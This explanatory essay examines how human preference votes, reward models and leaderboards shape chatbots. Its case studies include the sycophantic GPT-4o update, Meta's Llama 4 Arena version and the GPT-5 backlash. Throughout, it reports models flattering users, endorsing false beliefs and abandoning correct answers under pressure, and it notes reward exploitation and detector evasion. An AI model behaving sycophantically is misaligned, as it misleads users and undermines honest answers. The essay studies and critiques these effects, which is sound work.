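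These differences can still matter when choosing a model. For some frequently compared pairs of models, one model's share of the wins varied by 25 to 40 percentage points depending on the kind of decision. Those gaps overstate how useful the categories would be in practice, because Prolific categorises each decision only after the person has made it. National differences were smaller. DeepSeek's models ranked three or four places higher among Americans than among Britons, while Claude Opus ranked three or four places higher among Britons.

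### How few votes decide first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing 0.003% of the votes, or one or two in 50,000, was enough to change the leading model on Arena.

Their method takes two closely ranked models and estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between them. It then removes the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, recalculates every score and checks whether the order has changed. The removed votes don't have to be between these two models, because beating a third model also raises the leader's score.

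This is a worst case, because the researchers chose the votes whose removal would affect the ranking most. Losing the same number at random would rarely have any effect. The top two models were almost tied, so their order was very weak evidence of which was better, but the result doesn't mean that the whole leaderboard is arbitrary. Rankings from MT-bench, a test with prepared questions and expert judges, were less sensitive to removing votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues think the experts and the careful questions are the likely reason.

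When models' scores are close, a modest preference for style can decide their order. On SEAL Showdown's September 2025 list, the top two models were 19 points apart, less than half of what one standard deviation of extra length added to a model's score on Arena in 2024. More votes would reduce the random error in such a gap, but they wouldn't remove the effect of voters' preference for length. Companies can add to the problem by testing several versions privately and publishing only the best score, a practice that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) investigates.

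Some leaderboards group models that can't be reliably separated. Scale AI ranks a model below others only if they still score higher after accounting for the margins of error, and four models shared third place on its 2025 list. Prolific sorts models into tiers. Someone choosing a chatbot has good reason to try more than one of the models that share a rank.

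## What happens when models are trained on these judgements

Suppose people choose a flattering answer over an equally good plain one 56% of the time. On a leaderboard, a model that always flatters would score about 43 points higher than one that never does. Training on the same votes can have a much larger effect, because it can turn a model's occasional flattery into its usual style.

### From a slight preference to a habit

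During preference training, developers limit how far the chatbot can drift from the original model, because a reward model makes mistakes and a chatbot that chases the score alone will exploit them. The usual goal is to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × distance from the original model

The distance from the original model is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages ln(new probability / original probability) over the trained model's answers. Beta (β) sets how heavily training penalises this distance. The lower beta is, the further the chatbot can move from its old behaviour to increase the reward.

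The best possible balance has a simple form. For each answer to a given prompt,

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the new probabilities are scaled to add up to one. At the best balance, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This requires reward − β × ln(new probability / original probability) to be the same for every answer, and rearranging that condition gives the formula. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) bases its theory on this formula, but defines beta as the strength of training, the inverse of β here. Direct preference optimisation relies on the same relationship.

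A 56% win rate for flattery corresponds to a reward bonus of 0.25 under the Bradley-Terry formula. With a beta of 0.1, which *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) used for direct preference optimisation, training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by exp(0.25/0.1), or about 12. If the original model flattered in 10% of its answers (odds of 1 to 9), the trained model flatters in about 58% (odds of about 1.35 to 1).

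| Beta | Odds of flattery multiplied by | Share of answers that flatter |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 10% |
| 1 | 1.3 | 12% |
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 12 | 58% |
| 0.05 | 148 | 94% |

People's taste for flattery is the same in every row. Only the developer's choice of beta changes.

The example assumes that flattery adds exactly 0.25 to an answer's reward and that flattering and plain answers are otherwise equally good. It also assumes that the reward model has learned people's preferences perfectly and that training reaches the best possible balance, which real training only approximates. If other flaws in flattering answers lowered their reward by more than 0.25, training would make flattery rarer.

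The same rule also strengthens good qualities. If a correct answer beats a wrong one 73% of the time, its bonus is 1, and with a beta of 0.1 its odds rise about 22,000-fold. A model can therefore become more accurate and more flattering at the same time. Accuracy and flattery conflict when the user believes something false, because an answer can't then both agree with the user and be correct.

Some developers use the reward model without further training. The chatbot writes several answers and the user sees only the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. If 10% of answers flatter and all are otherwise equal, a batch of eight contains at least one flattering answer 57% of the time, and even a tiny bonus for flattery makes such an answer win. In practice the answers differ in quality, which weakens the effect.

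### When training increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out when this process makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. For each prompt, they divided the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. Agreement increases if the average of exp(reward / β) is higher among the agreeing answers.

The size of the increase depends on how often the original model agreed. In the flattery example, a model that started at 1% instead of 10% would have reached only 11%. A model that almost never accepts a particular falsehood is therefore fairly safe from this kind of amplification.

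Under gentle training, the group of answers with the higher average reward becomes more common, but under stronger training a few unusually high-scoring answers can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction scores 0, while nine in ten agreeing answers score −0.5 and the tenth is charming enough to score 0.5. Agreeing answers score worse on average, and gentle training with a beta of 10 would make them slightly rarer. Stronger training with a beta of 0.1 would make them more common, because it would greatly increase the share of the charming answer.

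Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in reward to comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. The difference depends on the average log-odds of the agreeing answer winning, rather than how often it wins. If the agreeing answer won 60% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% in the tenth, the average would be slightly negative, and gentle training would reduce agreement. A few errors that nearly everyone rejects can therefore outweigh a mild preference for agreement in other comparisons.

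To see how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and public reward models scored them. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

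The second result is less informative than it looks, because the researchers sorted the questions by reward and then selected answers by reward. The first result is more informative because it shows that these reward models gave the correction a higher reward on most questions, but gave agreement a higher reward on a large minority.

Shapira and colleagues also suggest that the bias should be strongest when people judge answers to their own prompts, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to pick the answer that shares it. Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, whereas the paid workers in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* judged answers to other people's mistakes. The suggestion is plausible, but Shapira and colleagues did not test it.

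### How little biased data it takes

Length was the best-known style problem in preference training before researchers turned to formatting. Papers from 2023 and 2024, including one by Singhal and colleagues (2023), described models that had learned to write needlessly long answers that looked more helpful. Zhang and colleagues asked how much biased data it would take to produce a similar problem with lists and bold type.

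Researchers took a collection of comparisons and removed all those containing the format they were testing. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had the format and the rejected one was the same answer without it. They trained reward models on the resulting data and tested the models on 200 further pairs that differed only in format.

| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Version with a list scored higher | Version with bold type scored higher |
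|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The last row amounts to a few hundred pairs. It is close to a worst case, because the added pairs were the only examples of the format in the data and they all favoured it. Ordinary votes are more mixed. Among about 50,000 Arena votes, 38.8% of winning answers and 31.7% of losing ones contained a list. Still, the experiment shows that a reward model can learn a strong preference for a format from very few examples if no other examples contradict them.

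The researchers then used these reward models to train chatbots based on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. The chatbots used more lists and bold type after training, and the increase was larger when the reward model was more biased. Formatting increased even with the reward model that had no added bias, so removing formatted examples from its training data had not solved the problem.

Formatting increased most when the chatbot kept writing new answers for the reward model to score. After one round with 20,000 prompts, it used about as much formatting as a chatbot trained on all 60,000 in a single pass, and further rounds added more. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to adding a list being easier than improving the content. None of these chatbots came close to putting a list in every answer, presumably because training stopped well before reaching the balance that the formula describes.

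### Models trained on people's own ratings

The reward models in that experiment learned from data the researchers had deliberately biased. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead trained models on ordinary human ratings, then tested them on some of the people who gave those ratings.

In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbots' answers for a dataset called PRISM. The researchers used these ratings to tune Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had already put through preference training. In 2025, 530 of the same people, from 52 countries, returned to try four models without knowing which was which.

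The first model was the ordinary Llama. The second was trained on everyone's pooled ratings. The third was trained on the same ratings but also had a short code for each person, learned from that person's choices. The fourth was a Llama model that had no extra tuning but received a written description of the user.

Each participant discussed four topics, including emotional wellbeing and a controversial subject. For each topic, they typed an opening message, saw an answer from each of the four models and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models side by side for at least two minutes before ranking them and rating them from 0 to 100.

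| Model | Share of first-answer choices | Odds of ranking first after the chat, relative to ordinary Llama | Rating relative to ordinary Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned, with a personal code | 31.8% | 1.7 | +5.8 |
| Tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | 1.6 | +4.3 |
| Ordinary Llama | 22.0% | 1 | 0 |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | 0.8 | −3.6 |

People clearly preferred the tuned models to the ordinary one on all four topics, including emotional wellbeing, which the original ratings had not covered. They also said they would pay 33 to 43 cents more a week for the tuned models, though nobody actually paid. The personal code added only about 1.5 points to the ratings and made no clear difference to the rankings, so most of the gain came from tastes that people shared.

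### What the tuned models had learned

The tuned models also wrote longer answers. Their first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the ordinary Llama and 262 for the model with a description of the user. Each extra 100 characters in a first reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. The models whose answers people originally rated had instructions to stay under 50 words, partly to keep length from influencing people, but the tuned models still became wordier.

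By a rough calculation, length alone could give the tuned models about 1.25 times the ordinary model's odds of being chosen, since their answers were 49 characters longer and each extra 100 characters went with 1.57 times the odds. The observed figures were 1.31 for the model tuned on pooled ratings and 1.46 for the one with the personal code. For the model with the description, the same calculation gives 0.82, and the observed figure was 0.80.

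Kirk and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by including length in their regressions. The model with the personal code kept a significant advantage on all three measures (first choice, ranking and rating). The other tuned model's advantage shrank much more. The model with the description no longer did significantly worse on first choices or rankings, so its short answers had probably hurt its results. These results don't show whether people wanted the additional information in longer answers or just liked the length.

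The researchers also had GPT-5.4 score the answers from 1 to 10 on four traits. The table compares the two tuned models with the other two. Its last column shows how much ratings differed for each extra point on a trait, after adjusting for length and the other traits.

| Trait | Change with tuning | Rating points per extra point on the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.9 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.3 |
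| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.1 |
| Willingness to take a position | −0.11 | No clear effect |

The tuned models scored about 7 points higher than the others. Multiplying the columns suggests that greater specificity could account for roughly 2.2 of those points, sycophancy for 1.1 and relationship-seeking for 0.7. These estimates are approximate because the traits varied naturally and an AI judged them, but they suggest that people rewarded useful detail more than flattery, and that training gave them more of both.

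People can also reinforce a model's sycophancy during a conversation. In chats with at least three user messages, a more sycophantic message from the user tended to precede a more sycophantic reply from the model. The reverse was also true, but the association was weaker.

A chatbot's position on the screen had a small effect on its ranking. The rightmost chatbot ranked first 28.6% of the time, compared with 23% to 24% for each of the other three. The researchers shuffled the positions, so this did not favour any model.

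Replacing people with simulated users would make position bias worse. When GPT-4o played each participant and read that person's conversations, it ranked the model it read first highest 33.8% of the time and the model it read last highest 15.0% of the time. It chose the same favourite as the person in only 40% of cases, whereas people's own ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

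The test took place two years after the original ratings, but people judged the tuned models after only one reply or a few minutes of conversation. *PRISM-X* therefore shows that training on brief judgements produces models that do well in brief judgements and makes them somewhat more sycophantic. Whether people would still prefer these models after a month of use is unknown.

### Sycophancy from other sources

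A sycophantic chatbot doesn't prove that voters rewarded sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* found that much of the sycophancy was present before preference training, and two more papers from 2026 help explain why.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families. Some were base models, which have learned only to continue text. Others had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and some of those had also gone through preference training. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and used two kinds of pressure.

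In one test, the question came with a claim such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model already shifted towards the claimed answer, and generally shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who was usually wrong. In the other test, the user objected to the model's answer without offering a reason or an alternative. Base models mostly kept their answers, while every model with further training gave up correct answers more often than its base model did.

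This second habit had appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family, but in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. The tests covered small models that answered with a single letter, so larger models that reason before answering may behave differently. Even so, the results rule out human votes as the only source of sycophancy.

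Yao and colleagues also found that later training makes models much firmer in their answers. A firmer model may keep its answer even if a user's claim influences it as much as before, because it favoured that answer more strongly to begin with. Counting how often a model changes its answer can therefore make it look less sycophantic when it has only become more certain, including of wrong answers.

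Preference training can also increase sycophancy without human votes. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, an open model with publicly released training data. The model abandoned correct answers under pressure 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% of the time after direct preference optimisation.

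In about half of the training pairs, the preferred answer came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B. GPT-4.1 chose the preferred answer in most of the rest. Hardly any of the conversations showed a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. When only one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time, so anyone reading the data would have expected it to discourage sycophancy.

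But the large model was 22.5 times as likely as the tiny one to give in under pressure, and training on pairs of answers moves a model towards whatever distinguishes the model that wrote the preferred answers from the one that wrote the rejected answers. When Blank and colleagues trained a model only on pairs from these two models, it gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the preferred and rejected answers, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 further pairings of models, the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in explained about three-quarters of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy.

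The researchers removed up to 60,000 suspicious pairs from the roughly 260,000, using a method that had worked for another unwanted behaviour, but the sycophancy remained. They suggest choosing preferred and rejected answers from models with similar levels of sycophancy, for instance by drawing on a large pool of models. The drawback is that more capable models often write the better answers and are also often more sycophantic.

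### Correcting the test for length

The mildest remedy is to correct the score that developers use to compare models, without changing how the models are trained. AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed rival. Its results were easy to inflate by asking the model for more detail. One version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

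Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression to these verdicts:

P(model beats rival) = logistic(model + length + request)

The logistic function is the one in the Bradley-Terry formula. The model term measures how good the model is, and the request term accounts for some requests being harder than others. The length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers but levels off, so adding words to an answer that is already much longer has little effect. To get the corrected score, the researchers set the length term to zero, which estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

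With this correction, the same version of GPT-4 scored between 41.9% and 51.6% whatever its instructions on length. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the rise could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Arena did not yet correct its own ranking for length, so the closer match suggests that GPT-4 had overvalued long answers even more than voters did.

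Length correction creates a new way to cheat. A developer could cut off the model's answers to requests it handles badly, and the regression might then attribute the losses to length and raise the model's score. Dubois and colleagues guard against this by keeping the estimated length effect small unless the data strongly support a larger one. Correcting the test also doesn't change the reward model, and if that still favours long answers, training will go on producing them.

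### Penalties and balanced examples

Developers can also subtract a penalty from the reward during training. A length penalty takes off a fixed amount for each extra token, which is simple because a computer can count tokens. A penalty of 0.25 per 100 tokens would cancel the effect of 100 tokens of padding whose appeal to people adds 0.25 to the reward, but it would also take 0.25 off an answer for including a 100-token warning that a hot iron can melt polyester.

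Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs. It is just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common, and they prove that it changes the trained model as little as possible. For the flattery example, the penalty would be 0.25. They have not trained a model with it, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found less sycophancy in best-of-N selection.

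Agreement is hard to detect because a model can endorse a false belief by what it leaves out. Any detector will make mistakes, and training against it may teach the model to agree in ways the detector misses.

Another approach is to balance the training data so that a style appears in both rejected and preferred answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with rewritten answers, which brought reward models closer to human choices on average, mainly on vagueness and jargon. But fixing some biases can make others worse. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model before and after other researchers retrained it on data designed to remove several biases. Its preference for bold type fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

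Deleting formatted examples has greater drawbacks. When Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing bold type or lists, they lost 57% of their data. The resulting reward model was nearly neutral on both formats, but its accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions fell from 83.1% to 75.5%, and it also did worse in the other three categories.

### Separating style from quality in the reward

Zhang and colleagues had more success with a reward model that gives each answer two scores, one for quality and one for format. Training pushes the sum of the scores to predict which answer people preferred. It also pushes the quality score to have no correlation with the number of lists or bold passages, and the format score to correlate with them strongly. The format score is meant to capture the preference for formatting, so that developers can discard it and train the chatbot on the quality score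 alone.

Fewer than 2% of answers contained bold type, so many batches of training data had no examples of it. This made the correlation unstable and damaged the reward model. The researchers fixed the problem by grouping the formatted answers together and skipping the correlation requirement in batches that had none. The table shows the effect of correcting for both bold type and lists with this fix. The accuracy figures leave out test pairs in which only one answer had bold type or a list.

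| Measure | Ordinary reward model | With separate quality and format scores |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for bold type | 89.0% | 50.5% |
| Preference for lists | 92.5% | 53.0% |
| Accuracy on ordinary chat | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Accuracy on difficult chat | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Accuracy on safety | 83.1% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy on reasoning | 85.1% | 89.7% |

This is the best of these remedies because it almost eliminates the bias with little loss of accuracy. But the developer has to know in advance which features to remove and be able to count them, which is easy for lists but not for flattery or unearned confidence.

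Oprea and Bâra instead gave the reward model explicit features alongside each answer's text: its length, a toxicity score, an indicator of whether it was a refusal, and a measure of how closely it matched the prompt. This improved the model's predictions of human choices. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model reached 0.84, while no version without the extra features reached 0.74. But better prediction doesn't necessarily mean less bias, because if people choose an answer for its length, a reward model that predicts their choices more accurately will reward length too.

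Removing a bias also requires deciding how much of a preference is a mistake. Zhang and colleagues treat a 50% preference for the formatted answer as ideal, because their test pairs contain the same words with and without the formatting. But formatting can also make an answer easier to use, and a neutral reward would not encourage a chatbot to put the twelve steps for resetting a router in a numbered list.

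## Released models that were shaped by brief approval

Researchers who train a model for an experiment know what went into it and can train another without the ingredient they suspect. When a company releases a chatbot, outsiders have only the finished product and what the company or its employees say about it. These accounts may describe one model in detail, but they lack a comparison model. The best-documented cases are from 2025: an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o.

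### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for nearly a year. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. One user, as a joke, proposed opening a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, and the chatbot told them the plan had promise. The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

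Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which followed on 2 May, it explained the training and testing in more detail.

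The last stage of OpenAI's training combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI thinks each change looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

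For example, suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a plain one on the main signal but 0.6 higher on user approval.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on user approval | Effect of flattery on the total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | −0.12 |
| 80% | 20% | −0.04 |
| 70% | 30% | +0.04 |

If two changes each moved ten percentage points of weight to user approval, flattery would still be slightly penalised after either change alone, but rewarded after both. A developer who tested the changes only separately would not see the problem.

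### Good test results and uneasy testers

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

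Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because signals from users were favourable, and later called this the wrong decision. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. According to three employees in the Times investigation, before the release the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal tests, but the employees' version makes the decision to release the model look much less like an oversight.

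OpenAI is also more certain about some parts of its explanation than others:

| Claim | How firmly OpenAI puts it |
|---|---|
| The update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic | As a fact |
| The thumbs signal was an addition to the reward | As a fact |
| Evaluations and A/B tests looked good, but some testers were uneasy | As a fact |
| Several changes combined to cause the problem | "Early assessment" |
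| The changes weakened the main reward signal | "We believe" |
| User feedback amplified the shift | "Likely" |
| Memory makes sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

OpenAI knew what it had changed and what its tests had found, but it inferred why the model became sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries state the cause more firmly. They report that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, but don't describe the analysis behind this conclusion.

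### What OpenAI changed, and whether the appeal had faded

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, take hands-on testers more seriously, let some users try models early, and announce even small updates. In the shorter account, OpenAI also said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, but it didn't define this or give a period for measuring it.

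Users of HH reportedly came back more often, so counting return visits would also have supported the release. Testers would have needed to ask people about the quality of the advice or check it themselves.

The episode is weak evidence for a sweetness effect. People in the A/B tests liked the update, while those who complained online were OpenAI's most vocal users, and there is no sign that anyone who liked it in the tests later complained. The complaints also came within days, which left users little time to tire of the flattery. By then, some users were deliberately baiting the chatbot into ridiculous answers. Someone who enjoyed a compliment on her own essay would probably think less of it after seeing the chatbot praise the idea of a soggy cereal cafe.

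### Millions of side-by-side choices

OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on users' quick approval since long before the April update. In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) describe how this training made the model so popular. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and asked which they preferred, and OpenAI trained the model on a distilled version of the results. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization".

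People who worked on the model told Schechner and colleagues that early versions trained heavily in this way showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. But when OpenAI entered one of these versions anonymously on Arena, it did far better than expected. The number of daily ChatGPT users also rose, which one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. Some employees had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

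Of the reports about these releases, this one comes closest to showing that training on quick choices can win quick votes without making a model more capable. But it relies on the memories of unnamed people, and nobody has published the scores. Science questions are also a poor test of whether a chatbot writes better emails, so some of the gain with voters may have come from a real improvement in everyday help.

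### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 as an open model, which anyone could download. Meta advertised an Arena score of 1417, but its announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version" that Meta didn't release. Interconnects' *Llama 4*, an analysis of the launch, notes that many people found the model on Arena drastically different from the one available elsewhere.

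The experimental version ranked second on Arena. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, it dropped to fifth when Arena controlled for style. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when Arena added it.

Length and formatting therefore seem to explain only a small part of the difference between the two versions. The rest could come from tone, which the correction didn't cover, or from better answers to the kinds of questions Arena's users ask. But ranks measure the size of the gap only roughly.

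In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and changed its policies. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta replied that it experiments with many versions of its models and had optimised this one for chat. The article also notes that Arena hadn't expressly forbidden customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name.

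Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder. This confirms that Meta presented the results misleadingly. It doesn't show that the chat version was worse to use, since nobody outside Meta could try it for a month and compare.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

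*The Leaderboard Illusion* identified 27 unreleased Meta models on Arena's main site in the run-up to Llama 4, and 43 including those on its image leaderboard. Google had ten. A company that tests this many versions and publishes only the best score will tend to publish one that is too high, even if the versions are identical.

Suppose a model's true score is 1300, but luck in the voting makes each measurement either 1290 or 1310, with equal chances. A single entry scores 1300 on average. If the company enters the same model twice and publishes the better result, it gets 1310 three times out of four, for an average of 1305. With five entries, it gets 1310 unless all five are unlucky, which happens once in 32 tries, so the average rises to about 1309 even though the model hasn't improved.

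Real measurement errors follow something closer to a bell curve. A margin of error of about 20 points either way, which is typical of a model with roughly a thousand votes, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10. The expected gain from publishing the best score is then:

| Identical versions tested | Average gain in published score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 |
| 50 | 22 |

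The researchers tried this on Arena by entering two identical copies of a small model, Aya Vision 8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Based on the margins of error, a gap at least this large would arise by luck about a quarter of the time, so the result isn't statistically unusual, but it shows that luck alone can move a model several places in the ranking.

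They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The gap is probably too large to be due to luck alone.

### How large the effect is

*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures for the gain in its simulation. In a summary, testing 10 versions adds about 100 points, but in the main text, testing 20 adds about 50. The versions' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and about 27 to produce the second. Both are far larger than the random error in a score based on a thousand votes, so the simulation must include real differences between the versions.

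Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said that even this would disappear as new votes came in. Its estimate is plausible, because with 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard deviation from luck is about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical versions would score about 14 points too high.

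Arena is right that new votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but the part that comes from real differences in how much voters like each version remains. Suppose 27 versions are equally accurate, but differences in style give their true scores a standard deviation of 15 points. If luck adds variation with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring version will score about 36 points above average. New votes would remove about 11 of those points, leaving 25.

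Arena sees this remaining gain as a benefit, because its tests help companies find their best models. That's fair if voters' quick choices are a good guide to which model is best. But if the versions differ mainly in length or cheerfulness, the company will have selected the style that wins quick votes, without training on any votes. This works like best-of-N selection, except that the company is choosing between whole chatbots instead of answers.

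*The Leaderboard Illusion* could not show how much Meta gained, because the researchers didn't have the private versions' scores. For the same reason, they couldn't tell whether Meta published the version with the highest score or chose one for other reasons.

### Access to tests and data

The researchers also argued that only a few favoured companies knew they could test many versions privately. Arena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024 and that any company could submit as many models as the site had room for. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. Arena said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

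Private tests also give a company more of the questions that Arena's users ask. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from none to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on Arena's questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to do well on questions like Arena's, but not how much more often Arena's human voters would prefer its answers.

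In response to the criticism, Arena planned to label a released model's score as provisional if the company had tested more than ten models at the same time. The label would stay until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. This would correct well for scores inflated by luck, but companies could still select models for their appealing style.

### From GPT-4o to GPT-5

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after training the new model to be less sycophantic. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, scores both models on prompts that resemble real conversations and might draw out flattery. Lower scores are better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering scored 0.040. In early tests with real users, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75%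 less often to paying users.

These are large reductions, and the results from real conversations make it less likely that the model had only learned to pass a fixed test. But OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. If the same grader or a similar one produced these results, they may not reflect subtler kinds of flattery.

Protests began within hours of the release. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that users called the new model cold and robotic, and that one wrote in a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. By that Sunday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring GPT-4o back, and paying users could select it again.

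### The same models without their names

Blind comparisons found a much weaker preference for GPT-4o than the protests suggested. Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings to AI developers, had 490 paid raters hold 850 personal conversations, such as asking for sensitive advice or venting. The raters wrote their own prompts and compared answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 without knowing which was which. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and called the rest a tie.

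Leaving out ties, GPT-4o won about 53% of the time, a lead of about 19 points on a leaderboard. A gap at least this large would occur about one time in eight even if the models were equally popular, so Surge AI is wrong to call this a clear preference for GPT-4o. Surge AI had also chosen the topics on which GPT-4o's admirers thought it was best, so a fair sample of all requests might have favoured GPT-5.

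Flattery probably wasn't the main reason for GPT-4o's small lead. Raters noted some sycophancy in only 9% of its answers and 2% of GPT-5's. They more often praised GPT-4o for natural phrasing and emojis. They marked both models down for sounding robotic in over half of their answers, partly because of bulleted lists. People who strongly prefer structure in answers to factual questions may find it jarring when they want someone to listen.

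In another comparison, an anonymous developer's website showed visitors pairs of unlabelled answers and then told them which model they had preferred. This time, VentureBeat reports, a slight majority of the visitors who posted their results on social media had picked GPT-5.

That sample is self-selected twice, because people chose to take the test and then chose whether to publish the result. Someone who had defended GPT-4o and then picked GPT-5 might post the result as a funny surprise or keep it quiet. The developer had also told both models to give short answers without formatting, so that visitors couldn't recognise them. This made the test properly blind but removed some of the expansive style that GPT-4o's admirers missed.

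Neither comparison shows that the protesters were mistaken about their preferences. They had used GPT-4o for months, some as a confidant, and a single unlabelled answer can't reproduce that history. Some had also objected to losing older models they used for particular tasks, much as Coca-Cola's customers had objected to losing the old formula. To test their loyalty, OpenAI would have had to give them both models under neutral names for several weeks, with their saved memories intact.

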